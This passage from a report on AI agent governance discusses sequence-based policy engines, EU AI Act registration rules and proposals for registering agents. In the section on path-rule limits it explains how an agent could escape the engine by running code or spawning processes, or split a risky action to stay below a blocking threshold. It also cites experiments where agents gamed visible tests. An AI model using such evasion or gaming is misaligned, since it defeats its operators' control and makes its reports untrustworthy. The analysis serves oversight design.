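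The best indication that rules about sequences work also comes from elsewhere. Muruaga's list of forbidden combinations, a simpler form of the same idea, stopped every data-stealing attack in a benchmark when the list was complete, but far fewer when one pair was missing. Such rules can therefore work well, but someone has to identify the dangerous sequences beforehand.

### Where path rules fall short

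A path rule can only use steps that the engine observes. If an agent writes a script that reads a database and sends the result to a website, the engine may record a single step, "run code". Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such scripts in a sandbox that reports each system call as its own step, though they have not worked out how to connect this to the engine. An agent that can run code might also bypass the engine by starting other processes. They consider restricting or isolating code execution necessary for high-risk uses.

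Delegation raises a similar problem. The main agent's summary should at least include the most sensitive data that a sub-agent read, but it is unclear whether a sub-agent's violations should count against the agent that delegated to it. The design covers one organisation. If another company supplies logs of its agent's steps, the owner can detect violations afterwards but can't prevent them. The hotel agent returns only an answer, so the travel agent's owner would not have logs to check.

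The scores are also not yet real probabilities. Kaptein and two co-authors work with Kyvvu, a company that sells an engine of this kind, and its current version treats the scores as ratings of severity. To turn them into probabilities, someone would need many recorded runs in which people have marked the violations. Without this, B has no exact meaning. Adding policies creates trouble as well. If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is

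1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

and the engine might block an action that none of the ten would have blocked alone. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies without enforcement at first, to see what they would have stopped.

Finally, the framework assumes that agents don't plan around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues thought this reasonable for the agents of March 2026, which they believed had no incentive to do so, but they called it fragile. Vaid's experiments, in which agents gamed visible tests against their instructions, make the assumption look weaker. An agent that knows its threshold could similarly split one risky action into several that each score below it.

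### What the EU register requires

These systems all serve the organisation that runs the agent, whereas an official register also has to serve people outside it. The European Union has the most developed rules for official registers. Under the AI Act, the provider of a system in one of the high-risk areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, must register itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, this duty also applies when the provider has assessed a system in one of those areas as not high-risk.

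In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing that extension by ending registration for systems that their providers did not consider high-risk (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The Council, which represents the member states, restored the requirement in its negotiating position (Hyperight, *EU AI Act Update*).

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the law postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. The duties for AI built into regulated products such as machinery apply from 2 August 2028.

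The Act requires providers to keep their entries up to date. Entries don't list tools, so a provider that adds a tool has to update the entry only if the tool makes something else in it wrong. If a hiring agent switches from one service that extracts text from CVs to another, its entry would normally still be accurate. If the provider adds a tool that searches applicants' social media accounts, the entry's description of the data would be wrong and the provider would have to correct it.

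A larger change can also trigger a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act, if the provider did not plan the change in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. Providers of agents therefore have a reason to describe a range of permitted tools from the start. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's role and responsibilities, which could happen if it connects its own powerful tools to a hiring agent it has bought.

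The Act deals with what happens during a run mainly through logs. Kaptein and colleagues note that high-risk systems must record their operation automatically, so an inspector might find in the logs what is missing from the register. But the register isn't linked to what a system does while it runs, and *Law at the Speed of AI* estimates that most agents fall outside Annex III, so the travel agent would probably need no entry.

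### Proposals for registering agents

Several legal scholars want registers for agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that conventional monitoring may not work for agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret, and that governing them requires new infrastructure to make them visible. The ideas Kolt surveys include identifiers that show when an agent took part in an activity and identifiers similar to business registrations.

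Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, develops the comparison with companies into three levels of registration.

| Level | What the agent's deployer does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Obtains a unique identifier for the agent | The legal system can identify the agent |
| Standard | Also records attributes such as its function, responsible deployer and data permissions | Legal protections, including limited liability |
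| Full | Also posts a bond and adopts a contract for resolving disputes | Money and a procedure are available if something goes wrong |

Werbach expects deployers to join voluntarily for the legal protection, and insurers to use the records to price policies. Courts could remove the protection from those who abuse it. The scheme deals with harm mostly after it occurs. *Law at the Speed of AI* instead proposes that software check each significant act against the agent's recorded authority and refuse acts outside it.

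Governments have moved more cautiously. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create a registration system where agent providers certify that they comply with the bill's duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would register companies, not individual agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Estonia is testing identity codes for agents, and that no national digital identity system in force covers agents yet.

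### Whether to register something that keeps changing

The strongest reason to register agents is to identify who is responsible for them, rather than to list their components. A company's register entry identifies whom to hold responsible even as its staff and suppliers change, and an agent's entry could do the same. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes "orphan" agents whose deployers have died, dissolved or hidden their identity, and proposes that an agent without a registered owner should be unable to do business.

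Registration could also correct an incentive that Kolt finds in the law of agency. Someone's liability for an agent depends partly on how much they control it, so an owner could reduce that liability by supervising less. If the registry entry sets out the agent's authority before it acts, the owner will find it harder to argue that they had nothing to do with a harmful act. Early registration helps because an agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier acts.

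A practical objection is the number of updates. The server packages that Ameur and colleagues studied averaged about 2.4 changes to tool definitions per package per month. At that rate, an agent that used ten packages would have around 24 changes a month to report, though the changes were unevenly spread. If a public office had to approve each one, it would either delay useful updates, including security fixes, or approve them without review.

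It is also unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often already several running instances based on different models. A coding agent that starts 20 sub-agents could need one registry entry or 21. An inspector couldn't tell from one entry which sub-agent caused harm, but if there were 21, most would describe programs that had already stopped. Arbel and colleagues propose a registry that publicly ties the actions of AI systems to known humans, and suggest that the state offices that register companies could run it.

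Registries have little effect on people who don't register their agents. Attackers can avoid registering, and some honest users may not register because it takes work and reveals information. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that the benefit of its scheme depends on the share of agents that join. AI Frontiers describes a lighter arrangement in which a third party holds an agent's profile and the other side of a transaction decides how much of it to check. A train ticket seller might check nothing, while a bank might ask who is responsible for the agent.

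These objections are strongest against a register that tries to list components. It would be better for the official register to hold facts that change slowly, such as the responsible person, the purpose and the limits on the agent's authority, and for the operator's manifests and run records to hold exact versions. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a similarly limited public register, with the contents of agreements and interactions kept elsewhere. The disadvantage is that outsiders would depend on operators' records. If researchers found a flaw in a package, they could learn from the register whom to ask about a particular agent, but that operator could answer only if it had kept the records.
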